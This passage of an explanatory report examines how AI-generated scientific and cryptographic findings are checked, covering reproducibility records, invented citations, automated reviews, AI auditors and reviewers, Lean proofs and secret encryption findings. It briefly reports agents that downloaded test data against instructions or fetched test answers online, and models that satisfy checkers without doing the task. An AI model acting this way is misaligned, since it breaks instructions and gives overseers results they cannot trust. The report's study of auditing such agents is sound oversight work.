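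|---|---|---|
| Data | To redo the analysis independently | Edison: available for five discoveries, promised for two |
| Code | To recalculate the numbers | 83% of systems release code; Edison linked its notebooks |
| Prompts and settings | Because small changes can alter the result | Edison published its prompts |
| Logs | To see failed attempts and discarded data | 38% of systems release logs or the random seeds needed to repeat a run |
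| A frozen model version | To run the same agent again | Anyone can store an open model; for others, access depends on the company |

These items allow two checks. Rerunning the saved code shows whether it produces the reported numbers, and doesn't require the AI model. Rerunning the agent shows whether its choices were arbitrary, but this is impossible if the company has withdrawn the model.

The data are the most valuable item on the list because outsiders who have them can do without the original code. The Russell inquiry showed this when it rebuilt CRU's temperature curve, and the experts who tested Kosmos worked in much the same way. If an agent used private medical records, publishing its code would not be enough to let outsiders reproduce its results.

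### Invented citations in a government report

In May 2025 the US government published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children, from a commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A week later, the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the studies cited in the report did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, named as the author of one, said she had not written it. The Washington Post found that some web links in the report contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds, which strongly suggests that someone had used ChatGPT. The White House blamed "formatting issues", and the government replaced the references.

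Invented references are among the easiest AI errors to catch, because a program can look up each title. Google's team checked all 1,814 references in ScientistTwo's papers and found no invented ones. The government could have run the same check before publication.

NOTUS also found real studies whose authors said the report had misdescribed them. A program that only confirms that a study exists would miss these errors. As with the IPCC's Himalayan glacier date, someone has to read the source to catch them. The corrected references did not show whether the report's conclusions had been based on evidence or whether someone had added citations after the conclusions were written.

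### Twelve medical reviews in two days

Doctors rely on systematic reviews, which collect every relevant trial of a treatment and combine the results. The Cochrane organisation publishes some of the most respected reviews. A review usually takes more than a year, partly because two people must independently screen thousands of papers.

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) presents otto-SR, a system that uses language models to screen papers and extract data for systematic reviews. It identified 96.7% of the relevant papers, compared with 81.7% for pairs of human reviewers, and both correctly rejected about 98% of the irrelevant ones. Its data extraction was 93.1% accurate, compared with 79.7% for the human reviewers.

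Cao's team then used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, a task they estimate would take people 12 years of work. According to a conference abstract of the study, the system processed 146,276 citations and found nearly twice as many eligible studies as the original reviews had. In at least half of the reviews, it wrongly excluded no eligible studies. The added data made the results of two reviews statistically significant and removed the significance of a third, so the extra studies could affect how doctors treat patients.

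There are reasons to be cautious about otto-SR. The first version of the paper called it an "end-to-end" system, from the initial search to the analysis. The revised abstract limits the aim to validating screening, data extraction and the assessment of bias in trials, and to assessing whether rapid updates are feasible. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* notes that the team had not released the tool as of 2026, so outsiders could not test it on other reviews.

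It is also hard to say what counts as a correct answer. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, which tested an older model, points out that human reviewers often disagree about whether a trial is biased. When a model's judgment differs from theirs, it may be wrong, or it may reflect something they missed. Someone also has to judge whether each of the extra studies that otto-SR found belongs in the review.

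Even so, screening and data extraction are among the stronger cases for relying on AI. They consist of thousands of small decisions that people can check against the papers, and the human reviewers otto-SR has to match are far from perfect. But deciding how far a set of flawed trials should change medical practice is closer to Kosmos's interpretation statements, of which 57.9% held up.

### Records that human scientists do not keep

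Some researchers think AI will make science easier to audit. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes AI science as having "intrinsic auditability" because developers can store all the code, every intermediate result and the agent's written reasoning. Human scientists rarely record the analyses they abandon. CRU's scientists could not have produced a complete history of their temperature record, and nobody has a log of how the IPCC's authors chose which papers to read.

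There is now some evidence for this argument. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, built an agent that saves its work after every step, in a fixed structure that links each result to its code. They took 50 claims from its report and falsified 25 of them to make the results look better. They then asked another AI system to find the false ones, and measured its success with the F1 score:

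F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score combines precision (the share of flagged claims that were false) and recall (the share of false claims that the auditor flagged). The best auditor scored 0.965 with the full records. With only the report, it scored 0.268, which is lower than the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging all 50 claims.

The same auditors did less well with records from Kosmos, even though those records were extensive. In one case, the false report gave an error rate as 34% when it was actually 43%. Only five of nine auditors noticed, because the true figure was buried in the output of a notebook. This result supports *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026), which argues that logs are necessary but not enough, and that developers should link each claim to its evidence.

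Queen and colleagues gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in an AI-written paper. The four who could question an AI auditor with access to the records found an average of 3.5 errors, while the four who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25. The groups were tiny, and the researchers were testing their own system. They also point out that these experiments measure whether a report matches its records. An agent could accurately record and describe a bad analysis.

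The records did expose one real fault. The agent had downloaded test data for a protein problem, against its instructions. An AI auditor traced the download to a particular round of work, and the researchers restored an earlier saved state, blocked the source and continued. They also excluded Kosmos from the comparison because it had fetched test answers from the internet. Luo and colleagues had found no such leak in their two agents, perhaps because the answers to their invented puzzle were not online.

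### Proposed standards of evidence

Luo and colleagues want journals to require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Mo also wants research software to record everything automatically, including the exact model version, the prompts and the settings. Since people can't read it all, Mo proposes three levels of checking. Software would check every result for consistency, people would inspect a random sample along with anything the software flagged, and experts would fully review the highest-stakes claims. A named person would be responsible for each AI contribution. Mo acknowledges that this would cost money and could expose private data. No major journal required such logs when Mo wrote.

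Some researchers already follow parts of these proposals. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports every run of an agent rather than only the most successful ones, which removes one opportunity for selective reporting. A reviewer built on a different company's model reruns each study from its records before the agent revises the paper. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), agents from 35 laboratories kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. The full archive is public.

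These standards would make selective reporting by an agent much easier to detect, but they would be less effective against a person who runs an agent many times and publishes only one log. Medical researchers address a similar problem by registering trials in advance. A government that commissions an AI analysis could likewise require its staff to register the question before the first run and keep every log.

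### Can AI reviewers do the checking?

People could not read all these records, so AI would have to do much of the checking. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI reviewers on 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The researchers planted 357 errors in the papers. These included mathematical mistakes, wrong numbers, misrepresented citations and general problems such as contradictions, and ranged from subtle to blatant.

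The best reviewer found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics, and the best in machine learning found 81.1%. Most reviewers raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of the points that Zubeldia and colleagues checked in the original papers. The choice of model mattered most. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Two small models trained specifically on peer reviews found almost none.

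Tools helped when they gave the model something it lacked. Anthropic's Claude Code, which can run programs, found 91.1% of the wrong numbers in astrophysics papers. Misrepresented citations were the hardest errors to find. Skepthical, a reviewer that Zubeldia's own team built, always retrieves the cited papers and found 46.7% of these errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. In machine learning, the best systems found about 60% of them, possibly because their training covered that literature better.

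Other systems check a paper against its code. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, which reads the code for each claim and then runs it. Maier concludes that the 936 agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code. The agents' experiments mostly concerned small language models, so running code could settle almost every question, which it often can't do outside mathematics and computing.

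AI reviewers are therefore useful for finding wrong numbers and code that doesn't match the text, though a reviewer may share the mistakes of an author built on a similar model. They are cheap enough to run on every report before a minister sees it. But in these tests, researchers mostly planted errors in text the reviewer could read, while the most serious fault in Gemini's draft on the Atlantic circulation was that it left out evidence. To test whether AI reviewers catch such omissions, researchers could remove the contrary studies from a sound review, rewrite its conclusion to match, and count how many reviewers notice that something is missing.

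## AI findings in cryptography that governments acted on in 2026

In late 2026, governments had to respond to two sets of AI findings about encryption. Anthropic published one set in full, with mathematical proofs, which are among the few AI outputs that anyone can check completely by computer. Anthropic and OpenAI kept the evidence for the other set secret, but officials still asked people to act on it.

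### What encryption protects

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank logins, private messages and Wi-Fi networks. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* also lists cars and city power grids.

A browser and the website it is visiting have usually never shared a secret, so they use public-key cryptography to agree on a key. This relies on a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but no published method lets today's computers recover them from the product in any useful time. RSA, an old and widely used system, relies on this calculation, while elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different one.

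Cryptographers rarely have a proof that the reverse calculation is hard. They believe it is because skilled people have tried for decades to find a fast method and failed. A faster method would weaken every system that relies on the calculation. Because a software patch can't fix the underlying mathematics, banks, hospitals and armies would have to move to a different system, which takes years.

Old messages are also at risk, because spies can store them now and read them once they have a method. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has warned that adversaries are already storing them, as quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

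Governments had begun replacing RSA and elliptic curves before the AI findings, because a large quantum computer, if someone builds one, could break both. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 giving US agencies until 2035 to finish the switch, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. NIST, the US standards agency, has approved several replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already support ML-KEM.

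### A new attack on lattices

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on problems about lattices. A lattice is a regular pattern of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper but in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the point nearest to a given spot is easy on graph paper, but it seems extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions with only an awkward description of the pattern. Both standards use structured lattices, which have extra regularity that makes keys shorter and programs faster. Cryptographers had wondered whether attackers could exploit that regularity.

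On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. The main one presents an AI-discovered quantum algorithm that uses the regularity of structured lattices to solve certain problems on them in quasi-polynomial time.

"Quasi-polynomial" describes how quickly the work grows with the problem size, n. Polynomial work grows as a fixed power of n, such as n³. Exponential work can grow as 2ⁿ, which doubles whenever n increases by one. Quasi-polynomial work usually falls between the two. A typical formula is n^(log₂ n), whose exponent grows slowly with n.

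| Size n | Polynomial: n³ | Quasi-polynomial: n^(log₂ n) | Exponential: 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 256 | 17 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10⁷⁷ |
| 1,024 | 1 billion | 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³⁰⁸ |

Doubling n from 512 to 1,024 multiplies an attacker's work by about 10¹⁵⁴ under the exponential formula, but by only about 500,000 under the quasi-polynomial one.

Such formulas leave out constants, which can matter more than the growth rate. For example, if the true exponent of n were 16 log₂ n instead of log₂ n, the work at n = 256 would rise from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2¹⁰²⁴. The work needed for the new attack also rises steeply with the number of structured blocks in the lattice. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep each block at n = 256 and get stronger by adding blocks, so they don't grow in the way that would most favour the attack.

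Before the paper came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected a worse result. He wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) that the structured-lattice problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Once he could see the paper, he publicly refined this account. He added that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can reduce the overhead of extra blocks (update quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

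### What the outside cryptographers concluded

Anthropic had shared the results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared on the same day as the papers. It says the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to succeed against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Earlier attacks need vastly less computation, and even those are far beyond practical reach.

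The group expects someone to improve the attack soon, but can't say whether improvements will make the standards easier to break. It advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum systems, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also wants them to use the highest security level they can and to combine systems based on different mathematics.

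Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Its other results strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices. But how much a failed search for an attack reveals depends on how thorough it was, which a proof checker cannot measure. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Auditors of research agents want records of failed analyses for the same reason.

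On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the agency gave no technical details. The lack of detail mattered less for the lattice results, because anyone who doubted NIST could read the papers and CIRG's reasons.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

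Anthropic also released versions of the proofs in Lean, a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a program to check. The program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the basic axioms and what came before. Nobody has to know how the AI model found the proof or whether its account of its reasoning is honest, so Lean largely removes the problem of opacity for questions of this kind.

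A proof that passes Lean's check shows that the conclusion follows from the stated premises. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend. For example, someone trying to prove that an algorithm solves every problem of a certain type might accidentally define the type to require a number that is both even and odd. No problem fits that definition, so Lean would accept a proof of the theorem even if the algorithm didn't work.

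Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of mathematics that AI has translated into Lean, warns that although Lean has checked the proofs, people still need to verify that the formal statements match the original papers and that the proofs correctly state the major theorems they cite. Number 10's blog post *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) argues that a correct formal proof does not establish every claim in a paper, citing a document on departures included in Anthropic's release.

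Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% came with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which came with Lean code. The post treats Lean code as an important signal, but recommends further tests when AI wrote the code, and notes that in many cases nobody had yet run them systematically. AI models sometimes satisfy a checker without doing the intended task, and Lean has had a bug that undermined its guarantee.

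These problems are easier to handle than the faults in a research agent's paper. A theorem's statement and definitions are usually much shorter than its proof, so experts can focus on reading those, and anyone can rerun the proof after the developers fix a bug.

A bank could not decide whether to change its encryption from the proof alone, even if the proof were flawless. The lattice theorem describes how the work grows, so CIRG had to estimate separately, with help from AI models, how much work an attack on the actual standards would take. It then had to judge how the attack might develop. That judgment resembles an IPCC assessment, except that CIRG gave no probability and called improvement in the near future "reasonable to expect", which one reader might take as 60% and another as 95%.

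A proof checker is much less useful to climate scientists. Lean could certify the arithmetic of the one-line climate model, but not its number for the greenhouse effect, which people can only learn by studying the atmosphere. Programmers might one day prove that a larger model solves its equations correctly, but no proof could show that its cloud formula describes real clouds or that its projection for 2090 is right.

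### Weaknesses without names

The secret findings became public in stages. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", which, read strictly, does not rule out an immediate but narrow one. In its own release that day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat".

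The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum systems. In its guidance, it told them to find and remove several cryptographic methods it does not approve for those networks, including some widely used by websites and cryptocurrencies. As Matishak and Martin point out, the NSA did not say in the guidance that anyone had broken or weakened these methods.

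Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said slightly more the next day. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse: "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." Whitehouse said that it was unrelated to the lattice papers, posed no immediate threat, and would remain "the domain of national security" rather than a tool for criminals. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer.

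On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and did not say when they would publish. They also moved up their own switch to post-quantum systems, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

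Outsiders had to guess at the rest. Soghoian collects some of their attempts:

- Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said it had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that the problem affects RSA and elliptic curves.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's list that the discovery might be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves.
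- Bruce Schneier, a security expert, heard from a source he considered reliable that researchers had broken one such curve, P-256. He warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may mean only that an attack is faster than the designers intended.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought that people were reading too much into the warnings.

The first three accounts overlap, but they may not be independent, since all of them could be based on the same few briefings and the same NSA document. Aaronson had said that he could not trace the "chain of custody" of earlier rumours.

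Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported on 3 December that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. This was much less reassuring than it would have been in an open field, because the people with the evidence were keeping it secret.

### How much the confirmations add

Several facts make the secret findings credible. Two rival companies found weaknesses separately, although nobody has said whether they found the same ones. Britain's agency vouched for the discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI also decided to change their encryption early, which is expensive across a large company and suggests they believe their own findings.

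These facts provide fewer checks on the claim than they appear to. The British agency learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Martin's article doesn't explain how the agency checked the claim. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, supported the US advice, but their statement urged people to adopt post-quantum encryption without presenting evidence of a weakness.

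The NSA also has conflicting interests, since a weakness that endangers American systems may help it read foreign ones. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. He writes that much of the cryptography community regards the NSA as a "malicious actor". One reason is a random-number standard that NIST withdrew in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in it.

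The Russell inquiry rebuilt the temperature curve from public data, so critics of the Climatic Research Unit no longer had to take its scientists' word for it. Nobody outside the small group with access can check the secret findings this way. A minister can only judge the people who report them, with little evidence beyond their past conduct and motives.

### The case for secrecy

Unlike publishing a list of weather stations, publishing a method for breaking encryption could let criminals expose medical records, military messages and bank transfers before their owners had time to protect them.

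Security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw in private and publish it once a patch is ready, often within about three months. A longer period of secrecy is reasonable for a mathematical weakness because it takes longer to deal with. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what they found and are hurrying, expect to be changing their own systems until 2027.

Withholding the names of the algorithms is easier to defend now that AI has made small hints more useful. Aaronson describes how a cryptocurrency executive, Charles Hoskinson, posted a hash of the lattice paper's title before publication. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, which lets people prove later that they had the text without revealing what it says. Michael DeBono recovered the title by having AI models suggest plausible titles and testing each against the hash. A rival laboratory that knew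 which algorithm was weak could likewise concentrate its models on that one.

Secrecy may not last, though, since anyone with a capable enough model can look for the same mathematics. On 6 December, Reuters cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements.

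OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. Soghoian told Reuters the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

The pause also delays testing that the replacements now need, because cryptographers gain confidence in a system when people try hard to break it and fail. The case for keeping a known attack secret is therefore stronger than the case for stopping the research.

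### Checking a secret finding

Some checks are possible without publishing the method. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak about what they learn. He also wants NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak for the government. He understands that those who currently know have promised to stay silent. A panel with full access could say whether the mathematics is right and how urgent the danger is without disclosing any specifics. CIRG did similar work on the lattice papers before they were public.

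The companies could also publish a hash of their complete findings now, with enough random characters added before hashing to prevent guessing. When the findings came out, anyone could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered them, though not that they are correct. People could then compare the findings with what officials had said in December 2026. If officials had described them accurately, people would have more reason to believe the next secret warning.

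### Acting without the evidence

Quantum computers had already given governments a reason to abandon RSA and elliptic curves, so a minister can decide to do so without the secret evidence. But the published findings complicate the move, because Anthropic says they lower its "long-term confidence" in structured lattices, on which the main replacements rely.

CIRG's suggestion of combining two systems deals with this well, since an attacker would have to break both. But many current combinations pair ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. If the rumours about elliptic curves are right, the curve adds less protection than users think, and they have no way to find out.

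Without the evidence, it is harder to decide how fast to move. Soghoian warns that a rushed change could be costly and knock important systems offline. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up immediately. Britain's agency, which had learned of the discovery from its American partner, insisted that its deadlines were not optional but kept its existing 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. The agencies may have responded differently because they are responsible for different kinds of network or because they disagree about the danger, and an outsider cannot tell which.
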